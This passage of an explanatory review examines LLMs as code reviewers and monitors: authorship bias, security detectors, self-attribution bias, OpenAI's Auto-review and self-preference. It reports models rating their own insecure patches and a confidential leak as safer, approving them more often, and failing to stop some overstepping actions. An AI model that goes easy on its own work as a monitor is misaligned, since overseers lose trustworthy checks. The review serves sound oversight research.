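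The researchers ran each problem's tests to check whether the judge was right. They had first removed problems with unreliable tests, including those where the human solution failed and those where a function that did nothing passed. This left 184 problems in Java and 190 in Python. With the models' attempts added, the judges had 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions to assess.

To compare authors, Crupi and colleagues calculated a bias coefficient:

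bias = mean verdict − mean test result

A judge's bias is the share of functions it calls correct minus the share that pass their tests. If it accepts 70 of 100 functions and only 50 pass, its bias is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20, so it is too generous overall. A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because rejecting five good functions and accepting five bad ones would cancel out.

GPT-4-turbo scored −0.47 on human-written Java code, +0.41 on its own, and between +0.19 and +0.35 on the other models'. The other seven judges also had negative scores on human-written code and positive scores on model-written code, except for one score of zero. This looks like a large bias against human programmers.

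Much of the difference in bias follows from how the researchers chose the functions. Every human solution had to pass its tests to stay in the study, so the mean test result for human code is 1. The mean verdict can't exceed 1, so the bias on human code (mean verdict minus mean test result) can only be zero or negative. Judges could wrongly reject a human function, which lowers the bias, but they had no failing human functions to wrongly accept. The models' functions often failed, so judges had many chances to wrongly accept them.

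DeepSeek Coder 1.3B is an extreme case. It accepted 82% of the Java functions that passed and 79% of those that failed, so it could barely tell them apart. Yet its bias was −0.25 on human code and +0.58 on its own code. A judge that accepted about 80% of functions regardless of what they contained would produce similar numbers.

The same arithmetic applies to a better judge. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. Suppose that a judge had exactly these rates for every author. On the human solutions, all of them correct, its bias would be 0.72 − 1 = −0.28. On a model's functions, of which 30% pass, say, it would accept

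0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.566

or about 57%, for a bias of +0.27. It would seem to favour models heavily while treating every author alike.

But GPT-4-turbo's score on human code was −0.47, not −0.28. It accepted only 53% of the human solutions, compared with 72% of all correct Java functions. The way the functions were selected can't explain this difference by arithmetic alone, because both rates cover only correct code. The 72% includes the human solutions, so the rate for correct AI-written functions must have been higher. The published figures imply roughly 80%, assuming each model supplied about the same number of functions. GPT-4-turbo therefore wrongly rejected 47% of the correct human code and about 20% of the correct AI-written code.

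This still may not be an effect of authorship. The human solutions cover all 184 Java problems, including any that no model solved, while the correct AI-written functions come only from problems that a model solved. Those problems are probably easier, and a solution to an easy problem is probably easier to judge. Ruling this out would require comparing verdicts only on problems that both a person and a model had solved.

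Human solutions might also call code from elsewhere in the project that the judge couldn't see. Crupi and colleagues repeated their analyses on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems without such dependencies, and their findings about the judges' accuracy didn't change. Missing context therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason the judges did badly, though it may still have contributed to the difference between human and AI authors.

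Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model than code from itself or another model. Another of their tests makes this plausible. They took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and rewrote each without changing what it did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, so its verdict depended on more than whether the code worked. But the researchers didn't rewrite the functions to look more human or more like a model's, so the test doesn't show that unfamiliar human style caused the rejections.

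The experiment can suggest a gap in false alarms between human-written and AI-written code, but it can't measure a gap in recall because all the human solutions were correct. GPT-4-turbo missed half of the defective Java functions and 35% of the defective Python ones, but models wrote all of those functions, so there is no comparable figure for human-written code.

### Newer tests cover one kind of author

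Very few tests from 2026 give the same reviewer matched defects in human-written and AI-written code. Several recent studies have good ground truth, but only for one of the two kinds of code.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, made up for the lack of defects in human solutions by pairing each reference solution with a buggy version. They did this for more than 700 tasks from three standard collections. With the resulting 1,400-plus pieces of code, they could measure both missed bugs and false alarms. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models, each with three sets of instructions.

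The models often rejected correct solutions. They did so more often when the instructions also asked them to explain the verdict and propose a fix, perhaps because asking for a fix encourages a model to look for faults. GPT-4-turbo's harsh judgments of correct human code in the earlier experiment may therefore reflect a broader tendency to find fault. Jin and Chen had no AI-written solutions to the same tasks, so they couldn't check whether models find fault with those less often.

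*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) is closer to everyday review. It has 584 pull requests, each with a known defect and its eventual fix, and the reviewer can use the whole repository. The defects come from SWE-Bench, a collection of real issues and fixes in open-source Python projects. The test scores a reviewer separately on whether it finds the known defect and on what share of its comments someone could act on. OpenAI's action rates don't separate the two. A set of agent-written pull requests built in the same way would let researchers compare the share of known defects that reviewers find in human-written and agent-written code.

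If a reviewer scored differently on a test of human code and a separately built test of AI code, the difference would be almost impossible to interpret. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models' verdicts on code are sensitive to the choice of model, the format of the task and the wording of the instructions. Two separately built tests would usually differ in format and wording, as well as in how hard their defects are to find.

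### Security detectors face the same gap in the evidence

Researchers have trained models to find security flaws for years, mostly on human-written code, so these detectors should be a natural place to check whether authorship affects detection. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (2023) gave an early reason to expect that it doesn't, arguing that models learn to code from people and are therefore likely to repeat people's patterns, including bad ones. Its detector was meant to check both developers' code and model-generated code.

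Later findings cast doubt on that hope, even for human code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes work by Risse and Böhme, who found that leading detectors relied on features unrelated to the flaw and couldn't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. A detector like that might do well on code that resembles its training data but badly on an agent's code, where those features would be missing.

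A detector that does badly on AI-written code might do just as badly on human code from a new project. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports that detectors' performance drops considerably on codebases they haven't seen, partly because of mislabelled and duplicated training examples. If a detector scored 80% on familiar human code, 62% on unfamiliar human code and 60% on agents' code, only 2 points of the 20-point drop could be attributed to agents having written the code. A fair test would compare AI code with human code that is also new to the detector.

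Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, provide much of the AI-written code needed for a comparison. They collected 21,430 C and C++ functions from public project commits that carried signs of AI authorship, such as a tag naming Claude Code as co-author. They labelled 1,540 of the functions as vulnerable and 17,211 as safe. They leave it to others to test whether detectors trained on human code also work on AI-written code.

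Anyone who uses this dataset will have to be careful with its labels. Farhad and Dass labelled a function vulnerable when at least two of three automatic tools flagged it, and safe when none did. These tools look for suspicious patterns, so a function whose flaw doesn't match one would be labelled safe, and a detector that found the flaw would be marked as raising a false alarm. The researchers checked 100 functions by hand, but all of them had been labelled vulnerable, so the check doesn't show how many flaws the tools missed. The functions are also an uneven sample of AI-written code. About two thirds come from Claude Code, and 29% come from a single project.

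*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and AI-written code for the same tasks, but used conventional checking tools instead of AI reviewers. Its dataset contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 competitive-programming problems. People wrote 1,695 of the programs, and three open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote the rest. None of the three is a current frontier model, and short competition programs aren't much like pull requests.

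The comparison came out differently with each tool:

| Tool | What it does | AI-written programs flagged | Human-written programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | Searches the code for suspicious patterns | 34% to 46%, depending on the model | 45% |
| Sanitizers | Watch the program for memory and arithmetic errors as it runs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC | Explores possible inputs mathematically, up to a limit | 57% | 60% |

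The sanitizer percentages cover only programs that compiled, and the ESBMC percentages cover only programs on which the tool reached a verdict. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a sanitizer error were about twice as high for AI-written programs. A team that used only cppcheck would have missed this difference, because most of the tool's warnings concern code quality and it flagged human-written and AI-written programs about equally often.

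This doesn't show that cppcheck misses a larger share of the serious errors in AI-written code. To show that, the researchers would have to count how many of the programs with confirmed errors cppcheck also flagged, separately for human-written and AI-written code. They did count the overlap between the sanitizers and ESBMC, but only 43 human-written programs had a sanitizer error, and ESBMC flagged just 14 of those. They warn against comparing such a small number with the figure for AI-written programs.

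The difference in errors also depended on whether the programs passed their tests. Among programs that passed all of them, the sanitizers flagged 1.8% of the AI-written ones and 3.6% of the human-written ones, the reverse of the overall result. Only 19% of the AI-written programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human-written ones. A reviewer that sees code only after it has passed its tests may therefore see a very different mix of defects from one that sees every first draft.

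ESBMC also gives an unusually clear example of a gap unrelated to defects. At first it couldn't read 90% of the human programs, compared with 23% of Gemma's. The main cause was a line at the top of the file that loads the whole C++ standard library, which ESBMC couldn't process. The line appeared in 84% of the human programs and none of Gemma's. The researchers replaced it and made two other small edits that left the programs' behaviour unchanged. The share of human programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict then rose from 7% to 59%, above Gemma's, which stayed at 33%.

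## Does a model go easier on code it has just written?

In OpenAI's recall test, Codex reviewed code that Codex had written, so its lower recall on that code might have come from judging its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied one way this could happen. They found that a model often rates a patch (a proposed code change) as more correct or less risky when the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply than when a user presents the same patch in a new conversation. They call this self-attribution bias, which differs from self-preference, in which a model favours its own outputs over equally good ones even when nobody has told it who wrote them.

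### One patch in three formats

In a conversation with a model, each user message and each model reply is a turn. Suppose a model has written the coupon line from the online shop, which crashes on orders without a coupon. Khullar and colleagues would ask the model to rate the patch in three formats.

| Format | Where the patch appears | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, as a proposed patch | A rating of the patch |
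| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier reply | A rating of the patch above |
| Same turn | In the same reply as the rating | A patch, then a rating of it |

The fresh context is the baseline, and the shift is the difference from it:

shift = rating in a self-attributed format − rating in the fresh context

If the coupon line gets 4 out of 10 for correctness in a fresh context and 6 in the previous-turn format, the shift is +2. For risk ratings, leniency gives a negative shift, because a lower score means the model rated the code as safer.

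An experimenter can insert another model's patch into the conversation as if the reviewing model had written it. Khullar and colleagues used this to vary a patch's apparent author separately from its real author.

| | The reviewing model wrote the patch (on-policy) | Another model wrote the patch (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the user's message | Own work, presented neutrally | Another model's work, presented neutrally |
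| Patch in the model's earlier reply | Own work, presented as its own | Another model's work, presented as its own |

Ratings in the bottom row rose mainly when the model really had written the patch. If models were lenient towards anything in an earlier reply, ratings would have risen equally in both columns. In the discussion below their online post about the study, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers report that models showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches in the fresh context. The bias in code review therefore seems to require both that the model wrote the patch and that the conversation presents it as the model's own.

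### How much the bias weakens a reviewer

The patches were attempts to fix SWE-bench issues that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve. Khullar and colleagues chose these issues so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch in a single attempt, and the project's tests determined whether it was correct. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not in others.

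The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a random patch that passes its tests has a higher rating than a random patch that fails, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

| Format | GPT-5 rates its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's patches |
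|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | Not reported |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in the fresh context, compared with 8 in the previous-turn format and 11 in the same-turn format.

The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. The table follows the chart's caption, but in the text Claude Sonnet 4 is the reviewer for both columns. If the caption is right, the columns differ in which model reviewed the code as well as in whether that model wrote it, and Claude Sonnet 4 may just be less prone to the bias. The same-turn figure in the right-hand column is also puzzling because, according to the methods section, the study doesn't present same-turn results for code from elsewhere.

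The drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 avoids both problems if GPT-5 did all the ratings in that column. It also helps that Khullar and colleagues ran a further experiment in which models rated each other's patches. The difference between the previous-turn and fresh-context ratings was generally largest when a model rated its own patches.

The bias can also change a decision. In one setting, the researchers led models to write insecure patches and then asked the same models whether to approve them. The models were five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work. All the patches were insecure, so the result doesn't show whether the models also became more likely to approve sound code.

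Outside code review, some individual cases are more extreme than the average. In a simulation where models leaked confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### Bad patches gain the most

AUROC fell because ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones. Adding 2 points to every patch would have left their order, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. The scale itself may partly explain the difference, since a correct patch that already scores 9 out of 10 has less room to rise than a broken one at 4. Whatever the cause, a team that approves patches above a certain score will approve more broken ones, and raising the cutoff to keep them out would also block some correct patches.

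Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in the user's message and attributed it to the model, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Removing a phrase such as "you wrote this" from the instructions would therefore help little if the patch still appeared in the model's earlier reply.

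The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different reasoning budgets for rating the security of code and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. It sometimes did, which they think may be because the extra text makes the conversation less like one the model would have produced itself.

This is compatible with the effect of thinking budgets in OpenAI's recall test, because a model with more time might find more of the defects in its own patch and still rate it too generously.

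### Why a test on fixed code would miss the problem

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed collection of code written by other models or by people. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it is convenient because every reviewer sees the same examples. In on-policy evaluation, the model writes new code and then reviews it, as it would in use. If the bias appears mainly when a model reviews its own code, the fixed collection will make the reviewer look better than it is.

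Suppose a company uses the previous-turn format and approves patches that score at least 7. It tests the reviewer on 100 broken patches from another model. Five patches score 7 or more, ten score 6, fifteen score 5, and the other seventy score lower. The company concludes that its reviewer will stop 95% of broken patches.

In use, the reviewer rates patches that it has just written. If the broken ones are no better than those in the test but each scores 2 points higher, patches that would have scored 5 or 6 get 7 or 8. The reviewer then stops only 70% of broken patches and approves the rest. Adding more patches from other models to the test would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

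An off-policy test can still show the effect. Khullar and colleagues also used fixed computer-use scenarios, including phishing emails, and some models rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own. But when models judged the harmfulness of fixed essays on ethical questions, seven of the ten were harsher on average towards essays presented as their own. A company that relied on the essay test could conclude that its model judges its own work too harshly.

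The study's prompts were simple and its conversations short, whereas a real coding agent may work through many steps before it reviews anything. Khullar and colleagues also didn't test whether the bias persists when software summarises the earlier part of a long conversation to save space. They produced the patches for the same-turn format without also asking the model for a rating, which may have made the measured bias smaller than in practice. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, came out in August 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

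### Do other studies find the same bias?

The closest related studies test parts of the idea, mostly outside code. An earlier abstract, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that after experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The abstract uses the same term, self-attribution bias, and covers similar tasks, so it adds little independent support.

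Two later studies found that stated authorship can matter. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labeling work as the judge's own raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with labeling it as someone else's. That is roughly consistent with the half-point spread Khullar and colleagues found, if the scales are comparable. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models would abandon an answer when shown an argument against it. All seven models abandoned their answers more often when the prompt said the argument was their own, by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

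The effect may be fading in newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a position on a moral dilemma and varied whom the prompt attributed it to. Models adopted the position far more often when it was presented as their own past judgement, but this tendency was much weaker in the five newer models. Moral dilemmas, unlike code, have no tests to pass, so this is only weak evidence about code review.

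In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found no sign that models resist corrections to their own writing. They collected 85 drafts in which four mid-tier models had broken an instruction, such as to include a certain word, and offered a correction that a program had confirmed as correct. The models that had written the drafts, asked in the same conversation, rejected 15.3% of the corrections, while other models in new conversations rejected 20.4%. The difference could easily be chance, and some of the comparison models were much stricter than others. Still, the result suggests that a model may readily accept a specific correction even if it would have rated its uncorrected draft too highly.

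There is stronger evidence that models overlook their own errors when nobody points them out. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same errors either as part of the model's output or as text from an outside source, and models often corrected errors in the outside text that they missed in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this failure at 64.5% across fourteen open models. *Self-Correction Bench* reports a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which Khullar and colleagues tested.

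Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the open models' failure rate by 89.3%, so they could evidently correct many of the errors but didn't without the cue. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that their training contained few examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. That may also be why the cue helped these models when a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently help Claude Sonnet 4. However, the errors included mistakes in mathematical reasoning, and the researchers measured corrections rather than ratings, so it isn't clear that "Wait" would make a code reviewer stricter.

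### Does a fresh context fix it?

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the patch, with whatever information the reviewer needs, into a new conversation. A follow-up question in the same conversation is easier to build and can be cheaper, because the model can reuse its processing of the earlier text, but it produced less reliable ratings in their experiments.

The benefit is less clear when researchers count the errors a reviewer finds. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, ten of them code, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The table reports F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high.

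| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New conversation, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing the code in a new conversation worked clearly better than reviewing it a second time in the old one, but its lead over a first review in the old conversation was small enough to be chance. Song had originally reported a clear advantage over both. The advantage over a first review was no longer clear after an audit led Song to exclude one run, because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files.

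Differences in language and information also make the comparison harder to interpret. The model reviewed in Korean in the original conversation and in English in the new one, while the list of known errors was in Korean. Only the reviewer in the original conversation could see the request that had produced the work, as Song points out in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

Even without these problems, Song's result wouldn't contradict the one from Khullar and colleagues. A model could find the coupon crash in either conversation but treat it as less serious in the one where it wrote the code. The errors were also planted, so they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by misunderstanding the task.

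A separate review by the same model can be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote programs for 116 competitive programming problems, then reviewed and corrected their own drafts in a separate request. Review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed their tests from 71.6% to 84.5%, repairing 21 programs and breaking 6. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4%, with 3 programs repaired and 3 broken.

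The experiment didn't include a review in the same conversation, so it can't show how much of GPT-5.5's gain came from the fresh context. Some of the gain may have come from a second attempt at the problem, because the reviewer wrote the final program itself.

A fresh context also doesn't guarantee a realistic judgement. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent estimate the chance that a patch was correct. The agent used the same model that had written the patch. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where patches often span several files.

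| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their estimates separated good patches from bad ones only slightly better than chance. The 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found in a fresh context is therefore weak evidence of how well such a reviewer would do on harder work. A commenter on the online post noticed that even in their own data, most other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model. That would be odd if the ratings tracked correctness closely.

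Asking the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped somewhat. The share of broken patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the broken patches, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance. Starting a new conversation may remove a model's bias towards its own work, but the model can still miss the same kinds of errors as the copy that wrote the code.

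According to *Code review*, a page that explains Codex's source code, its built-in code reviewer starts without the conversation history and uses the session's model unless the settings specify another. If OpenAI's recall test worked the same way, the conversation history can't explain why the reviewer found fewer of the defects in Codex's code.

### Auto-review separates the agent from its judge

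OpenAI uses a similar separation in Auto-review, which it released for Codex in April 2026. Auto-review judges an agent's actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, rather than reviewing code. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and what it can reach on the network. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it, instead of a person.

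*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent and the reviewer are separate because they have different jobs. Training rewards the main agent for completing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. This argument would apply even if models had no self-attribution bias.

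The reviewer needs to know what the user wanted. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it receives the request and a shortened record of the conversation, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the results of its commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The record could still pass on some of the agent's assumptions. For example, if the agent has wrongly described a folder as temporary, the reviewer might conclude that deleting it is harmless.

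At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 of them. Such a high approval rate could mean that the agent rarely asks for anything dangerous or that the reviewer is too lenient, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on synthetic dangerous requests. It blocked 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped, for instance by transferring data the user hadn't meant to share, and 99.3% of attacks that used planted text to try to make the agent run hostile code or send out private data. The researchers still found ways to mislead it, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

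These tests measure how well the separate reviewer works, but not how much of its performance comes from being separate. Trębacz and colleagues didn't have the main agent judge the same requests in its own conversation, or compare how the reviewer judged its own model's actions and another model's. Both comparisons would need requests that the agents had just made, because a fixed set of synthetic requests, like a fixed set of patches, could hide the bias.

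## Does a reviewer react to coding style or to the author's name?

A reviewer can have clues about who wrote the code even in a fresh conversation. It might recognise its own coding style in a diff, or someone might tell it the author's name. Researchers separate these clues by either rewriting the code without naming an author, or changing the author's name while keeping the code the same.

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked whether models recognise their own code and whether they prefer it. They had five models (DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5) write Python solutions to short programming problems. Models then judged solutions in four tasks.

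| Task | What the judge sees | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise one solution | A single solution | Did you write this? |
| Recognise one of a pair | Its own solution and another model's | Which one did you write? |
| Match a name | Two solutions and the names of their authors | Which one did the named model write? |
| Choose the better solution | Its own solution and another model's, without names | Which one is better? |

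The study shows which features a judge relies on when it guesses who wrote a solution. It can't show how a judge treats human code, because models wrote all the solutions.

### Can a model recognise its own code?

When the judges saw a single solution, two thirds of the solutions came from other models. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore be right 66.7% of the time without recognising anything. Barkhordar and Thapa corrected for this with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the model's own code and to other models' code:

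balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(yes | own code) + P(no | another model's code)]

Always answering "no" gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-5 came close to doing this, since it never claimed to have written a solution. On a set of data-science problems, Grok usually answered "yes". It claimed 89% of its own solutions but also 72% of the other models', so it scored about 58%. That was the highest score of any model on any of the three problem sets, and the lowest was 49%. The models therefore had little or no ability to recognise their own code in isolation.

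Their scores varied much more when they compared two solutions, from 29% to 84%, but mostly tracked how often the judge's own solution was the longer one. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, the correlation was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Claude Haiku's solutions were longer than DeepSeek's in 89% of pairs, and it identified its own 83.9% of the time. Against GPT-5, its solutions were longer in only 33% of pairs, and its score fell to 31.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually mistook GPT-5's code for its own.

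The 14 combinations share models and problems, so the correlation could exaggerate how regular the pattern is. But the individual answers also fit the pattern. In 12 of the combinations, the judge picked the longer solution 59% to 87% of the time. GPT-5 seemed to rely more on documentation, especially docstrings, which are short descriptions at the top of a function.

A reviewer that infers an author from coding style may infer the wrong one. Barkhordar and Thapa gave GPT-5.3-Codex pairs of solutions, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which one Claude Opus had written. It was right only 7.8% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-5.3-Codex could evidently tell the styles apart but swapped the names. Claude Opus had written a docstring for only 7 of its 257 solutions, whereas the smaller Claude Haiku wrote one for 98% of its own. GPT-5.3-Codex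 may have associated docstrings with every Claude model, or it may have attributed the more polished code to the model it rated as stronger.

### One model's preference, and how it disappeared

When judges chose the better of two solutions, only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own code, choosing it over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of 254 pairs. But Claude Haiku's solutions may have been better, so Barkhordar and Thapa gave the same pairs to DeepSeek and to Gemini, which had written neither solution.

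| Judge | Chose Claude Haiku's solution, original code | Chose Claude Haiku's solution, normalised code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

On the original code, all three judges preferred Claude Haiku's solutions, which suggests that they had some merit. Claude Haiku's self-preference is how much more often it chose its own solutions than the other judges did, which is 75.2 − 63.4 = 11.8 percentage points compared with Gemini and 75.2 − 64.2 = 11.0 points compared with DeepSeek. The difference from Gemini amounts to about 30 more choices in 254 pairs. Among pairs in which both solutions passed their tests or both failed, the difference from DeepSeek was almost the same, at 11.4 points, so Claude Haiku wasn't just better at spotting working code.

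Much of Claude Haiku's preference for its own solutions seems to have been a preference for documented code. When only one solution in a pair had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose it 84% of the time and Gemini chose it 70% of the time, although the judges were told to ignore comments and docstrings unless they affected correctness. Claude Haiku also favoured documented code when it compared solutions by two other models. It showed no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's, which also had docstrings.

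The right-hand column of the table shows what happened after style normalisation, which removes comments, docstrings and type hints and replaces local names with generic ones. Suppose that a model wrote this version of the coupon function:

```python
def order_total(order: Order) -> float:
    """Return the total after the coupon discount."""
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    # Take off the coupon's percentage
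    return total * (1 - order.coupon.percent / 100)
```

Normalisation would turn it into this:

```python
def order_total(v0):
    v1 = sum(v2.price for v2 in v0.items)
    return v1 * (1 - v0.coupon.percent / 100)
```

The function keeps its name because other code calls it, and names such as `coupon` and `price` stay because they refer to parts of other objects. Both versions do the same thing, including crashing on orders without a coupon. In the experiment, normalisation changed none of the test results for the five models' solutions.

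Claude Haiku's preference disappeared when its choices were compared with Gemini's, and the remaining 4.3-point difference from DeepSeek could be due to chance. GPT-5 also lost its apparent ability to tell its own solutions from Grok's, with its score falling from 81.9% to 45.2%. Claude Haiku still often identified GPT-5's solutions as its own, probably because normalisation did not remove differences in length.

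But normalisation didn't make the code anonymous. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier to recognise authors from short sequences of characters. On normalised code, it identified the author in 93% to 96% of GPT-5's pairs and 58% to 83% of the others. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) and *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) also found that trained classifiers can identify which model wrote a piece of code. According to Barkhordar and Thapa's summary, the JavaScript classifiers were right more than 90% of the time when distinguishing among five models, even after a tool had compressed the code. Models evidently leave traces in their code that the judges didn't use when simply asked who wrote it.

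It is unclear how well these results apply to a current reviewer on a full pull request. The five models' solutions to the paired-task problems averaged only 7 to 20 lines. Most of the judges were small or fast models, and GPT-5 was the only flagship among the five. Barkhordar and Thapa point out that in earlier work on ordinary text, the most capable model recognised its own writing best. The tests on normalised code were also too imprecise to rule out scores up to 14 points away from chance.

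A team could normalise code before review, or include normalised copies in a reviewer's training data, but removing comments can also remove useful information. With a comment like "every order has a coupon", a reviewer would know which assumption to check. The experiment removed every style cue at once, so it doesn't show whether removing docstrings alone would have been enough.

### How to tell preference from quality

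Barkhordar and Thapa used other judges as their standard, but those judges have tastes of their own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed combining several judges into what they call a gold judgement and measuring the difference from it:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chooses itself − share in which the gold judgement does

In one of their results, Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own answers, although comparing its choices only with Llama-3.1-70B's would suggest that it favoured them. Qwen preferred its own answers to Llama's in 52.3% of pairs, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%, a difference of 2.3 points. The gold judgement, based on three other models, preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of pairs, 2.2 points more than Qwen did.

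The gold judgement agreed with human judgements in only 74 of 100 sampled comparisons, so a difference of two points shouldn't carry much weight. The questions were also general rather than about programming. Still, rewriting the answers in a common style reduced a smaller Llama model's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points. As in the coding result, style accounted for much of the preference, though not all of it in this case.

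For code, test results can provide a standard that doesn't depend on any model's preferences. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at pairs of solutions in which exactly one passed its tests. They called a model's choice of its own solution legitimate if that solution was the correct one and harmful if it wasn't.

Suppose a judge wrote the correct solution in 20 such pairs and the wrong one in another 10. It chose its own solution in 18 of the 20 and in 6 of the 10. Of those 24 choices, 18 (75%) were legitimate. But the judge still chose its own solution in 60% of the pairs where that solution was wrong.

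The study found that models better at writing code were also better at judging it, and when the strongest models chose their own solutions over another model's, they were usually right. But when the large Llama and Qwen models had written the wrong solution, they still chose it in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. These models came out in 2024, so newer models may have different rates.

Even a harmful choice doesn't prove favouritism, because a model can repeat the mistaken assumption behind its code when it judges that code. Researchers could separate this blind spot from self-preference by checking how often the model makes the same choice when another model has written the same faulty line. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful choices, but this doesn't show which problem caused them, because extra reasoning could help with either.

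Better models may not be fairer judges of their own work. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a self-preference of 21.6 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter version. But Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on general questions and found that stronger ones were often no less biased and sometimes more so. They used pairs of answers that two other models had rated as nearly equal, and subtracted a baseline measured in comparisons that didn't include the judge's own answers. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% when the judge compared the answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict.

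### Comments and names can change a verdict

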